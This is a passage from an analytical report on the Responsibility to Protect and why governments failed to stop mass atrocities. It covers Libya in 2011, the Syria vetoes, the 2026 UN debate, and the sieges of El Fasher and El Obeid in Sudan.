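In February 2011, protests broke out in Benghazi, in eastern Libya, against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled the country since 1969. His forces shot demonstrators, and rebels soon controlled much of the east. Gaddafi promised to hunt his opponents house by house. On 26 February, eleven days after the protests began, the Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo, froze the leadership's assets and referred Libya to the ICC. The Council had taken two years to make a similar referral for Darfur.

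By mid-March government troops were advancing on Benghazi, a city of about 700,000 people. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, which made a Russian or Chinese veto harder to defend. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It imposed the no-fly zone and allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out an occupation force. The text referred to the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population, but not to any such responsibility on the part of other states.

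French, American and British forces began attacking two days later, and French aircraft destroyed government vehicles outside Benghazi. NATO took command at the end of March. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote jointly that their mandate was to protect civilians, not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire that month. Gaddafi accepted it, though his forces kept fighting, and the rebels rejected it because it would have left him in office. NATO continued to bomb government forces as the rebels advanced, while France and Qatar supplied the rebels with weapons. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled from Sirte, and rebels captured and killed him.

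Western governments argued that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi commanded an army that was shelling Misrata and other towns. This was a reasonable argument for attacking that army, but it does not explain why they made so little effort to get a ceasefire once Benghazi was safe. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the government had let a limited mission drift into a policy of regime change. It also thought ministers had overstated the threat to civilians.

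Alan Kuperman, whose estimates for Rwanda were also pessimistic about intervention, calculated that NATO made the Libyan war about six times longer and at least seven times deadlier. He pointed out that Gaddafi had offered to spare rebels who gave up their weapons. He assumed that government troops would have taken Benghazi within days without large reprisals, which nobody can know. But nobody disputes that the interveners left the country to rival militias and that a second civil war began in 2014. The commission of 2001 had called for a duty to rebuild in order to prevent this kind of outcome.

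Russia and China accused NATO of abusing the resolution they had allowed through. Brazil was more constructive, and in November 2011 it proposed a "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would apply conditions such as last resort and proportionality and monitor how states used its mandate. These were close to the conditions that governments had dropped in 2005. Western governments disliked the proposal, partly because its first version would have required them to exhaust each pillar in order, and Brazil soon stopped promoting it. *Farewell the Responsibility to Protect?* (Gallagher 2025) notes how fierce the resistance was. This was a missed opportunity, because a monitoring rule might have given Russia and China less to complain about the next time.

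### The Syria vetoes

Protests against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, began in March 2011, the month NATO went to war in Libya. Assad's forces shot demonstrators, as Libya's had. On 4 October Russia and China vetoed a Security Council draft that condemned the repression and hinted at sanctions. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria "separately from the Libyan experience".

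Russia and China vetoed further Security Council draft resolutions on Syria in February 2012, July 2012 and May 2014. The first backed an Arab League plan for a political transition, the second threatened sanctions, and the third would have referred the case to the International Criminal Court. By July 2020 Russia had vetoed sixteen drafts on Syria. The UN human rights office estimates that the war killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years.

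Churkin's explanation was plausible in 2011. President Barack Obama had called on Assad to step down that August, so Russia had grounds to suspect that another resolution on protecting civilians would be used to remove a government. India and South Africa, which had no comparable interests in Syria, shared some of this suspicion.

The next vote, in February 2012, makes it harder to believe that Libya was the main cause. The sponsors had added a statement that nothing in the draft authorised force, and India and South Africa now voted for it. It received thirteen votes, and only Russia and China opposed it. Russia had its own reasons to protect Assad, who bought its weapons and gave its navy a base at Tartus. The two countries had also blocked resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, years before the intervention in Libya.

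The intervention in Libya made the vetoes easier to defend and probably lost the first draft resolution several votes, but Russia would very likely have protected Assad anyway. Its vetoes did not prevent a rescue, because other governments were not ready to carry one out. After a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the British House of Commons voted against military action. Obama asked Congress for approval, then accepted a Russian plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

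### Whether R2P is dead

Commentators have been declaring R2P dead almost since its adoption. Evans himself asked in 2008 whether its time had come and gone. In November 2011 the American writer David Rieff published "R2P, RIP". That same year, the political scientist Thomas Weiss pronounced it alive and well.

Gallagher, writing before the twentieth anniversary, thinks both descriptions are wrong. He uses a definition from the political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, who call a norm dead when violations are the rule rather than the exception and governments no longer use it as a reference point for their actions. Examples include the norms that once permitted slavery and colonialism. Governments constantly break R2P, but none argues that genocide is acceptable or that states owe nothing to its victims. Gallagher also compares R2P with the Genocide Convention, which did so little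 in the 1970s and 1980s that people could reasonably have called it a historical curiosity. States now invoke the convention at the International Court of Justice.

He still thinks R2P is in grave crisis. British officials in a unit set up in 2022 to prevent mass atrocities told him that they knew little about R2P or deliberately avoided the term. Each of the last four UN special advisers on R2P served less than three years, and they complained of too little support. The norm has no powerful champion. Some permanent members of the Security Council are accused of atrocities, and others arm governments accused of them.

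The people who designed R2P also relied on conditions that did not last. Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian academic and politician who sat on the 2001 commission, wrote twenty years later that its members had made three assumptions:

1. Coalitions led by the United States would be ready and able to protect civilians.
2. These coalitions would be able to get the Security Council's approval.
3. Voters in the countries that intervened would support protecting strangers far away.

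Ignatieff thinks the assumptions were sound at first and that the September 2001 attacks began to undermine them. The earlier cases suggest that he overestimates how sound they were in the 1990s. Clinton kept American troops out of Rwanda, delayed in Bosnia and bypassed the Council over Kosovo. Gallagher makes a similar point and identifies several other mistaken assumptions, including that governments would agree on when atrocity crimes were taking place. In 2019, 22 states signed a letter condemning China's treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang, and 37 signed another praising China's contribution to human rights.

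Critics doubt that R2P ever had much force. Aidan Hehir, a political scientist, calls it a hollow norm. Governments endorse it easily because they mostly talk about what each state owes its own people, and the Security Council still acts only when its members' interests coincide. Jeremy Moses, another critic, argues that the failure to invoke R2P clearly and forcefully over Gaza exposed its fundamental weakness. Defenders can cite Johannes Scherzinger's finding that about 65 per cent of speakers in the Council expressed positive sentiment towards R2P. But Hehir would also expect this, because governments can praise the norm without having to act on it.

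Gallagher is right that R2P survives as he defines it, but his definition is easy to satisfy because it includes the very old belief that mass murder is wrong. That belief would survive even if everyone forgot the World Summit. In 2005 governments added a promise to act together when a state fails to protect its people. They still refer to this promise, so it is not dead in Panke and Petersohn's sense, but the Security Council has authorised nothing like the Libyan intervention since 2011.

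### Agreement on the easy parts

Jarvis argues that a norm can also decay because its supporters protect the consensus around it, which would explain how support for R2P can remain high while its effect declines. Most researchers expect a weakening norm to lose both acceptance and compliance. After Libya, governments and UN officials concentrated on parts of R2P that provoked little resistance, such as development aid and stronger national institutions. The secretary-general's report for 2023, for example, dealt only with poverty, weak states and their link to atrocities. This focus kept sceptical governments involved, but reinforced the idea that protection is the responsibility of the state concerned. Jarvis studied statements in General Assembly meetings from 2009 to 2024 and attributes much of the change to rising powers, particularly Brazil and China.

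R2P looks healthy if judged only by votes. In 2021 the General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put R2P formally on its agenda. China and Russia were among those opposed.

The secretary-general's report of April 2026 fits Jarvis's description. Its first lesson from two decades is that R2P "begins at home", with other states in a supporting role, according to the United Nations. It recommends building prevention into public policy from times of stability through to recovery after a conflict. It also warns that sanctions on UN experts and action against ICC officials could discourage them from holding anyone accountable. Prevention of this kind is worthwhile and may well save more people than armed intervention, but it works best where a government wants to prevent atrocities, and the governments in Khartoum and Kigali were organising them.

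The Assembly debated the report on 6 July 2026. Fifty countries spoke, and most of them reaffirmed the two paragraphs of 2005. But the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) notes that very few mentioned a particular country in danger, unlike in earlier years. Those few cited Gaza and the wider Middle East, Sudan and Ukraine.

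Some supporters described a much narrower commitment than the one in the text. Nigeria endorsed the statement by the roughly 55-member Group of Friends of R2P, but its delegate then said that R2P applies only once violence has spread beyond a country's borders, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of the morning session. Paragraphs 138 and 139 do not require this, and such a rule would have excluded much of the killing in Rwanda. Myanmar's delegate, who speaks for the government that the army overthrew in 2021, was one of the few to ask for action under the third pillar. He said the army had killed more than 8,100 people, and called for a Chapter VII resolution and an end to the army's supplies of weapons and jet fuel.

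### Gaza, Cuba and the charge of double standards

Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised Gaza and the other occupied Palestinian territory. Many complained that governments which invoke R2P elsewhere had not applied it to Israel. Several, including South Africa, called Israel's campaign in Gaza genocide, which Israel denies. South Africa has brought a case against Israel under the Genocide Convention. Pakistan's delegate said countries which in 2005 had favoured intervening even without the UN were now unwilling to carry out the collective duty they had accepted.

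The complaint about inconsistency is well founded. The United States vetoed six drafts calling for a ceasefire or a pause in the fighting in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025, and continued to arm Israel. Speakers drew opposite conclusions from this inconsistency. South Africa, Qatar and Indonesia wanted governments to apply R2P to Gaza as well. Nicaragua and North Korea treated the double standards as proof that R2P is a pretext for interference. Their conclusion does not follow, because failing to protect one population does not justify failing to protect others.

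Cuba's delegate raised a more specific objection, asking who decides when R2P applies and by what criteria. The delegate also described the American blockade of Cuba as a way of creating a humanitarian crisis that could then justify intervention. The 2005 text answers the first question, since only the Security Council can authorise force, but it gives no criteria for deciding that a state is "manifestly failing", so a small country has to trust the Council's judgement. Cuba also wants a guarantee that nobody will act without the prior consent of the state concerned. That would remove the third pillar in the cases governments created it for, because a government that is killing its own people will not consent to being stopped.

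Russia's delegate said Libya had deprived R2P of any political future and blamed it for tens of thousands of Libyan deaths. Brazil also criticised interventions that had made conflicts worse, but remained willing to discuss how to apply R2P through the UN. The difference matters because a better-drafted mandate could meet Brazil's concerns.

### The American reversal

For about a decade the United States was R2P's most powerful supporter. Obama's 2010 National Security Strategy endorsed it, and in 2015 an American ambassador told the General Assembly that all states "have undertaken this responsibility" (Pressman 2015, *Remarks at the UN General Assembly Interactive Dialogue*). In 2018, under President Donald Trump, Congress passed a law on preventing genocide and other atrocities, and the Biden administration voted for the 2021 resolution.

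R2P was facing open criticism from several powerful countries by July 2025, when the news agency IPS (2025) reported on the twentieth-anniversary debate. A year later the American delegate called it "a dangerous concept" that erodes sovereignty and encourages intervention where a state has no strategic interest. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of the afternoon session, the delegate quoted paragraph 138, on each state's duty to its own people, but did not mention paragraph 139. The delegate also stressed that the commitment is political and not legally binding. This is true of the 2005 declaration, but the United States has a separate legal duty to prevent genocide under the 1948 Convention.

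The second Trump administration had also dismantled many of the offices responsible for acting on warnings. Its 2025 reorganisation of the State Department abolished the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which coordinated the government's work on preventing atrocities, and the Office of Global Criminal Justice. The US Agency for International Development, which funded prevention programmes abroad, stopped operating independently that July. American officials had known about the killing in Rwanda and Darfur, but the offices that existed then did little to stop it, so the closures will not decide whether the United States intervenes. But they leave fewer people whose job is to propose more modest measures early, when those are most likely to work.

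### Proposals to limit the veto

In 2013, after the deadlock over Syria, France returned to the commission's idea of restraining the veto. It proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocities, and Mexico joined it in promoting the proposal. By July 2026 the initiative had 118 supporters, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. The initiative does not require an amendment to the UN Charter, which the permanent members could block.

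A second proposal, the 2015 code of conduct of the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency Group, also covers elected members of the Security Council. Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and Britain have signed. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither initiative.

Even if all five permanent members accepted the pledges, a government could argue that they did not apply by denying that atrocities were taking place or that a draft resolution was credible. France's original plan also made an exception for vital national interests, as the commission had. Russia would certainly have claimed such an interest in Syria. France and Britain are giving up little, because neither has cast a veto since 1989.

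Liechtenstein led a more modest reform that succeeded. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The Assembly cannot override the veto or impose sanctions, but it can recommend measures. The country that cast the veto also has to hear other governments' objections in public.

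## El Fasher, 2023–2026

In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed, captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, after an eighteen-month siege. Its fighters killed at least 6,000 people within days and possibly ten times as many over the following weeks. Researchers at Yale University had been warning governments of a massacre since July 2023, and they tracked the siege by satellite. If outside powers fail to act mainly because they learn of a killing too late or doubt the reports, they should have done much better at El Fasher than in Rwanda. The warnings contributed to one Security Council resolution and perhaps a pause in the attack.

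### A second war in Darfur

Under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, the RSF grew into a rival to Sudan's regular army, with its own income from gold. Hemedti and the army's generals overthrew Omar al-Bashir together in 2019 and seized power from a partly civilian government in 2021. They then quarrelled over how soon the RSF should merge into the army, and on 15 April 2023 the two forces began fighting in Khartoum.

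In West Darfur the RSF and allied Arab militias used the war to attack the Masalit, one of the peoples the Janjaweed had driven out twenty years earlier. They killed Masalit men and boys in the state capital, El Geneina, and shot at families fleeing to Chad. UN experts later cited an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 dead in El Geneina alone. The British government said in November 2023 that reports from Darfur bore "all the hallmarks of ethnic cleansing" (Alton, 2023). Governments therefore knew before the siege of El Fasher what the RSF did to a city it captured.

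### What Yale predicted

The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health studies satellite images, phone data and online videos for signs of danger to civilians. It began working on Sudan for the US State Department in May 2023. In *Written Testimony* (2026) to the UK Parliament's International Development Committee, the lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, describes how it traced the direction of arson attacks across Darfur that summer. The RSF seemed to be moving to encircle El Fasher. As many as 1.5 million people, mainly Fur and Zaghawa, were sheltering in the city and the camps around it. The lab expected the RSF to take the city and kill them for their ethnicity, because the army's garrison could not or would not stop it.

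In July 2023 Raymond briefed members of the Security Council in private, and a British diplomat asked him what could prevent a massacre. He recommended moving a rapid reaction brigade from the UN force in South Sudan to El Fasher under a new mandate. The Council had about four months before the dry season made the roads passable for RSF trucks. "I am begging you… we are running out of time," Raymond told the diplomats. He said the troops would need aircraft, field hospitals, intelligence and an agreement with Sudan's government, and admitted that the Council was unlikely to approve the plan.

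The brigade was probably unrealistic. It would have had to travel about 900 km and protect a population larger than Kigali's in 1994 against an army with artillery. Sudan's government was pushing the UN out, and that December the Council closed the UN's political mission there at the government's request. Russia would probably have vetoed a force that Sudan opposed. But the Council had two years to try something less ambitious.

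The lab was right about the target and the victims, but less reliable about the timing. In November 2023 it concluded that an assault was imminent, almost two years before the city fell. Raymond says British officials told him in 2024 to report only once that El Fasher was falling, when he was sure. Officials who receive many alarming forecasts have some reason to ask for this. Kate Ferguson, who runs the British charity Protection Approaches, objected that genocide develops in a way that doesn't allow for a single warning. She was right, because by the time anyone could be sure, only a military response would still have been useful.

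### The siege and Resolution 2736

In January 2024 the Yale lab gave up its US government funding so that it could publish warnings independently. On 16 April it reported that attackers had burned nine villages west of El Fasher and that a siege had begun. The RSF was destroying the farms that fed the city, which the lab called a campaign of intentional starvation. The lab issued nearly 70 reports before the siege ended. By then the RSF had built an earth wall around El Fasher to trap the people inside. The World Food Programme last delivered food there in August 2024, according to the International Development Committee's *The Humanitarian Situation in Sudan* (2025), a letter to the foreign secretary.

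Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records a British minister telling the Commons on 30 April that he had raised El Fasher with the UN secretary-general the day before. Britain drafts the Security Council's resolutions on Sudan, a role known as "penholder". On 13 June the Council adopted Resolution 2736 by fourteen votes to none, with Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that the RSF lift the siege but set no penalty for refusing.

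Raymond told MPs in the International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the resolution worked for a while. According to a confidential source, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the RSF's main backer, ordered the RSF to halt its assault when the resolution passed. The lab saw vehicles stop on satellite images as it received the message. Tens of thousands of people escaped, perhaps more than 100,000. Raymond said the attack resumed once the UAE and the RSF judged that nobody would enforce the resolution.

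If this is right, it is the best evidence from El Fasher that outside pressure could save lives. But only Raymond's source connects the pause to the Emirates. The army also killed a senior RSF commander there the day after the vote, which may have disrupted the assault by itself.

The Council did not follow up. In November 2024 Britain and Sierra Leone proposed a further resolution on protecting civilians in Sudan. All fourteen other members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that it infringed Sudan's sovereignty. *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review*, a reply to Britain's aid watchdog, ICAI, calls the veto cynical. The draft would not have sent troops, so the veto did not prevent a rescue, but it showed the RSF that the Council was divided. The Council's arms embargo still covered only Darfur, and suppliers repeatedly broke it.

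### The last warnings

In late January 2025 David Lammy, then the British foreign secretary, visited Sudanese refugees in Chad. Raymond says he told Lammy's staff during the trip that Zamzam, a camp of at least 500,000 people south of El Fasher, was in immediate danger. He feared that its residents were too weak from hunger to survive an escape through the desert. The RSF burned part of the camp in February and captured it in April, while Lammy was hosting a donor conference on Sudan in London. Raymond knew of no British statement on the attack. He thought Lammy should have used the cameras that followed him in Chad to tell the RSF and its backer to stop or face specific consequences.

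On 26 September 2025 the lab told British diplomats in New York that the RSF was about to break through the city's last minefield. One diplomat despaired at the lack of options from London. Raymond's team drafted a cable for him to send, asking the government to plan at once for "a genocidal killing in El Fasher". Raymond believes the diplomat sent it but does not know. By then Yvette Cooper had replaced Lammy at the Foreign Office.

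The RSF took the army's headquarters on 26 October. Its fighters shot people in the streets and on the roads out of the city, and filmed themselves doing it. The World Health Organization reported that more than 460 patients and companions died at one maternity hospital. Pools of blood were visible in satellite images.

### How many people died

The two main death tolls cover different periods. Raymond cites the UN human rights office's conclusion that at least 6,000 people died in the first days of the massacre. His lab judged that 60,000 people may have been murdered in October and November, based on reports by people on the ground, UN figures, Sudanese journalism and satellite images showing more than 150 piles that looked like clusters of bodies. Neither figure includes those who starved or died in attacks before the city fell.

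Others have since repeated the Yale figure with more confidence than it deserves. *David Lammy 'Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan'* (Sheera, 2026) states it as fact and adds "more than". Satellite images cannot show how many bodies are in a pile, and nobody knows how many people were still in El Fasher when it fell. An MP who had visited the Chadian border told the committee that aid workers there had expected 90,000 people but only 45,000 arrived. That gap is alarming, but some of the missing may be prisoners or have gone elsewhere in Darfur. The true number is very probably well above 6,000, since the killing continued after the first days and the UN could not reach every witness. We may never know whether it approaches 60,000, because the RSF spent months burning and burying corpses.

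El Fasher has not recovered. A resident who went back told Human Rights Watch that the city looked as if a tsunami had hit it, according to the group's *Sudan* (2026), published on the first anniversary.

### The finding of genocide

On 19 February 2026 a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported on the siege and capture of El Fasher. The mission said the killings bore the "hallmarks of genocide". The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Atrocity Alert No. 471* (2026) describes the report more strongly, as the first by a UN body to determine that the RSF committed genocide there. The mission found at least three of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing, serious bodily or mental harm, and conditions of life meant to destroy the group.

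The mission inferred intent from the scale and pattern of the attacks, the selection of Zaghawa and Fur victims, and statements by commanders and fighters that they meant to kill and destroy. It wrote that the acts were "committed with knowledge, organization, and repetition" and accompanied by "dehumanizing and exterminatory language". The 2005 UN commission thought the attackers in Darfur mainly wanted to drive people out. At El Fasher, the RSF walled people in and starved them, which is much harder to explain as an attempt to expel them.

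The mission is not a court, and Britain still says that only a competent court should determine genocide. The United States had already declared in January 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide in Darfur, and had put sanctions on Hemedti and seven companies in the Emirates. El Fasher fell nine months later. As in 2004, the declaration did not lead the American government to do much more.

Other measures followed the mission's report within a week. On 24 February, four months after the massacre, the Security Council put sanctions on four RSF leaders, including Hemedti's brother and deputy, Abdul Rahim Dagalo. Two days later Britain launched a coalition of governments to prevent further atrocities in Sudan.

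### The Emirates as patron

Raymond told MPs that the drones, artillery and mercenaries that made the RSF's victory possible came directly from the Emirates, which deny backing the group. In May 2024 he showed British officials phone data that his lab had bought commercially. One phone had travelled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours, when no commercial flight served the route and no aircraft had broadcast its position. Phones like this one had recently been inside RSF headquarters in Darfur, and in Abu Dhabi they were carried to the premises of companies controlled by Abdul Rahim Dagalo.

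The data are good evidence that people close to the RSF's leaders travelled to Abu Dhabi, but not of what they arranged there. Separately, Human Rights Watch reported in May 2026 that Colombians linked to atrocities in Sudan had trained at Emirati bases. Members of the House of Lords have also pointed to exports of RSF gold through the Emirates.

Sudan's army-led government sued the Emirates at the International Court of Justice in March 2025 for complicity in genocide against the Masalit. The Court dropped the case two months later, because the Emirates had rejected its jurisdiction over such disputes when they joined the Genocide Convention. The judges therefore never considered whether the Emirates, as a patron, had breached the duty to prevent genocide.

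Gavin (2026), in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*, argues that some penalty would change the Emirates' behaviour, but that governments able to impose it fear losing investments or military bases. The United States relies on the Emirates as a mediator, and in 2024 made them a "major defense partner", a status it had given only to India. The Emirates also belong to the Quad, the group trying to end the war, with the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, even though they are accused of arming the side that took El Fasher. Foreign lenders could threaten Indonesia in 1999 because it was nearly bankrupt, but the Emirates are rich and can threaten other governments in return.

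Raymond says British officials told him the Emirates were putting significant private pressure on Britain, without saying what kind. The officials asked him to publish the phone data. He concluded that they wanted a university laboratory to make the accusation because the government would not. The lab published evidence about weapons instead, so that the RSF would not find out how the lab was tracking the phones.

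He thinks modest penalties would have been enough, such as sanctions on Emirati officials or anything that threatened Dubai's appeal to shoppers and tourists. He also blames the public, because hardly anyone demanded action, whereas crowds had done so over Darfur twenty years earlier. But the Save Darfur movement grew too late to stop the worst of the killing then, so it is not clear how much a second one would have achieved.

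### The British government's answer

Jenny Chapman, the minister responsible for Africa, gave evidence to the same committee straight after Raymond. She had not yet read his statement, but doubted that Britain had simply put its relations with the Emirates first. She said that about a dozen countries were involved in the war, and that naming one in public could end Britain's influence over it. She argued that Britain needed that influence to bring the suppliers and the warring parties to negotiations, and that a country willing to sell drones to the RSF could easily break off contact. The next day she told the House of Lords that she raised arms supplies in every conversation with the Emirates, according to Alton's *Sudan Is The Genocide Which Dares Not Speak Its Name* (2026).

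Her argument would be stronger if private diplomacy had achieved more. Britain kept its access to the Emirates throughout the siege, but the weapons still arrived. A public accusation might also have failed. Raymond said it would "absolutely" have saved lives, but conceded in the same answer that nobody can know what would have happened.

They also disagreed about a 2024 Foreign Office paper that set out four ways of protecting civilians in Sudan, including an international mechanism to prevent crimes against humanity and sexual violence. Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* says the government took the "least ambitious" option because of limited resources. Ferguson blamed the lack of any strategy for preventing atrocities and a long-standing reluctance among the officials who dealt with Sudan, rather than a lack of money. The 2024 election had also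 interrupted the work. One minister had asked her for a list of people to telephone about Sudan, and the election was announced just as she sent it.

Chapman said she did not think ministers had ever turned down the most ambitious option on Sudan. But she took over the Africa post only in September 2025, a year after the paper, so she could not speak from experience about who made the choice. Ferguson said that officials exceeded their authority if they made it without asking ministers. The aid watchdog, ICAI, has since found that the Foreign Office is pursuing more of the paper's options. The committee wrote to Chapman with further questions on 25 June 2026.

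Raymond is only one participant, he has strong feelings about a disaster he tried to prevent, and parts of his account rest on sources he cannot name. But Chapman did not dispute that the Foreign Office had received Raymond's warnings, and Ferguson, who often attended the same meetings, said that many of her dates matched his. The British government knew of the danger to El Fasher for more than two years but had no response that it was willing to pay for.

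### El Obeid, 2026

By the spring of 2026 the RSF was threatening El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, east of Darfur. About half a million people lived there, including between 100,000 and 200,000 displaced people. Drones struck fuel stations and then generators to make the city unliveable, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Across Sudan, drones killed at least 880 civilians between January and April, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Atrocity Alert No. 484* (2026). That was more than four-fifths of the civilian deaths that the UN human rights office attributed to the war in those months.

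This time governments spoke early and in public. In June the United States warned of atrocities, the UN secretary-general said the horrors of El Fasher must not be repeated, and Cooper said El Obeid was "on the precipice of an atrocity". In early July the UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate. Chapman explained that Britain was much more active than it had been over El Fasher because people had seen the videos of the killing there. Information about a massacre that had already happened did change how governments behaved.

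The warnings still mentioned no penalties. A Liberal Democrat peer, Jonathan Oates, suggested that years of statements without action had emboldened the killers, and Chapman agreed that statements were not enough. Asked about peacekeepers, she cited the secretary-general's view that a protection force was impossible while there was no peace to keep. She said she had asked officials that morning for new advice on whether the duty to prevent genocide applied. That duty had probably applied since at least the killing of the Masalit, under the standard of the 2007 judgment. In mid-July the deputy prosecutor of the International Criminal Court told the Security Council, "We cannot say we did not know," according to Arab News' *Why fears are growing that Sudan’s El-Obeid could become the next El-Fasher* (2026).

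The RSF did not take El Obeid. On 27 July two Sudanese military sources told AFP that the army had retaken the highway from Khartoum and pushed the RSF west of the city (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Sudan Army Retakes Capital Highway to Flashpoint El-Obeid*, 2026). Local people told allAfrica that the road was still closed and fighting continued along it. But *En Nahud and the beginning of the end of Sudan's war* (Al-Ghwell, 2026) reports that in the first half of November the army and its allies captured more than 30 towns and villages farther west. Al-Ghwell says that the army controls the air and that defections have weakened the RSF.

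The diplomatic pressure may have made the RSF or the Emirates hesitate in June, but there is no evidence of a pause like the one Raymond described in 2024. The army's advance is a sufficient explanation. Outsiders contributed to that advance mainly by arming the army, which got some of its drones from Turkey and Iran. UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026) shows that as late as September, when the British government was asked what it had said to the Emirates about the Colombian fighters, it replied that all outside support for the warring parties fuels the conflict.

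## Which explanations of inaction fit the cases

Most governments that stood by during mass killings knew what was happening but did not think stopping it was worth the sacrifice to them. Ignorance, inability to act, rules and support for the killers each explain some of the inaction, and inability to act explains most of it in occupied Poland in 1942. This report treats the Holocaust as three cases because the obstacles to outside action changed so much between 1938 and 1944.

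| Case | Did not know or believe | Cost outweighed the stake | Could not do much | Rules blocked them | Backed the killers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees from Germany and Austria, 1938–41 | No | Yes: jobs, fear of spies, Palestine | No | Partly: quotas, but officials also slowed visas | No |
| Occupied Poland, 1942 | Until November | A minor factor | Yes | No | No |
| Hungary, 1944 | For some weeks, about Auschwitz | Yes: aircraft kept for the war | Partly: threats worked only once Germany was losing | No | No |
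| Cambodia, 1975–79 | The public often; officials mostly not | Yes: Vietnam, rivalry with Moscow | Partly: a closed country | Partly: China's likely veto | China |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Partly, for about two weeks | Yes: Somalia | For many early victims | Partly: peacekeeping rules | France |
| Darfur, 2003–05 | Until early 2004 | Yes: the southern peace, terrorism, Iraq | Partly: a huge area | Partly: Sudan's consent | China, to a degree |
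| El Fasher, 2023–25 | No | Yes: relations with the Emirates | Partly: no force able to hold the city | Partly: Russia, Sudan's consent | The Emirates |

### Expecting a smaller massacre

Ignorance explains delays better than it explains continued inaction. The Allies had good grounds to doubt reports of the Holocaust until November 1942, and foreign reporters largely overlooked Darfur for a year, but governments changed their policies little once the facts were clear. Warnings about El Fasher came more than two years before the city fell.

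Officials could also know about a massacre but misjudge its size. Prudence Bushnell, who managed the State Department's early response to Rwanda, recalled colleagues telling her that "these people do this from time to time". According to the talk published as Carnegie Council's *A Problem from Hell* (2002), some 50,000 people had died in Burundi six months earlier with little protest abroad, and American officials expected something similar in Rwanda. This makes their surprise at the scale of the genocide more believable, but it is a poor excuse, because it means they expected tens of thousands of deaths and were prepared to let them happen.

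### High costs or low stakes

We can learn more about why a government stayed out from the measures it refused than from the claim that the risks and expense of intervening outweighed its interest in doing so. That claim is almost a truism, because it fits anything a government chooses not to do. A government that cares about the victims but fears losing soldiers will still take steps that involve little risk or expense, while one that hardly cares will refuse those too.

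By this test, the American government had little at stake in Rwanda. It would not jam the extremist radio or keep the existing peacekeepers in place, and it was slow to condemn the organisers. American policy on Cambodia was similar, since the government avoided even frequent public criticism because it wanted China's friendship. Over Darfur, Western governments paid for food, monitors and eventually a large peacekeeping force, but would not fight Sudan's army. The dangers of fighting explain that better than indifference does. Over El Fasher, the British government worried more about losing influence with the Emirates than about casualties, since nobody was asking it to send soldiers.

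Whether incapacity explains inaction also depends on the action in question. Governments often showed that they could not stop a genocide and then acted as if they could not reduce it either. No Allied army could reach Treblinka in 1942, and American troops could not have reached most of Rwanda's early victims in time, but these limits do not explain why consuls delayed visas in 1940 or why the Security Council withdrew peacekeepers who were protecting people.

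### Rules, vetoes and patrons

International rules were not the main obstacle, because states disregarded them when they had strong reasons to fight. India, Vietnam and Tanzania invaded without the Security Council's approval, and NATO bombed Serbia without it. The rules had more effect on governments that were only moderately willing to act. Australia would not enter East Timor without Indonesia's consent, and no country would force its way into Darfur.

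The UN Security Council cut the peacekeeping force in Rwanda without any veto. Vetoes elsewhere have weakened sanctions, investigations and diplomatic pressure, but in most of these cases no country was waiting for the Council's permission to send troops.

Governments and UN officials also made rules about when to send peacekeepers. Michael Barnett told the Carnegie Council audience that the UN could not relieve every crisis and used such rules to rank them. One rule was that peacekeepers should be sent only where there was a peace to keep. His boss at the American mission to the UN summed up the result as "If you really need us, we won't be there." Barnett thinks these rules made staying out seem morally right to decent people, and he had written in favour of withdrawal himself. But after Somalia, governments wanted restrictive rules because they did not want the costs of more missions,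 so the rules were partly a result of the reluctance they helped to justify.

Support for the killers explains the conduct of a few governments very well. China, France and the Emirates had the most influence over the perpetrators they backed and the least wish to see them fall. The United States was in a similar position in 1987 and 1988, when Saddam Hussein's government killed about 100,000 Iraqi Kurds. Washington saw Iraq as a counterweight to Iran and was helping it buy American farm products on credit. Peter Galbraith, a Senate aide, drafted sanctions that would have cut off this credit. Power recounts in *A Problem from Hell* that the White House, the State Department and the farm lobby defeated them. The sanctions required neither troops nor a UN vote. They might not have stopped Hussein, but the US government rejected them to protect its exports and its relations with Iraq.

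### Power's claim that the system worked

Samantha Power, who reported from Bosnia as a journalist and later became the American ambassador to the UN, interviewed more than 300 Americans involved in policy towards genocide for her book. She had thought of American policy in Bosnia as a failure but came to believe that "the system, as it stands now, is working". She meant that leaders succeeded in staying out, as they wanted, and faced no consequences for it. Amstutz quotes her as saying more bluntly that they "did not act because they did not want to".

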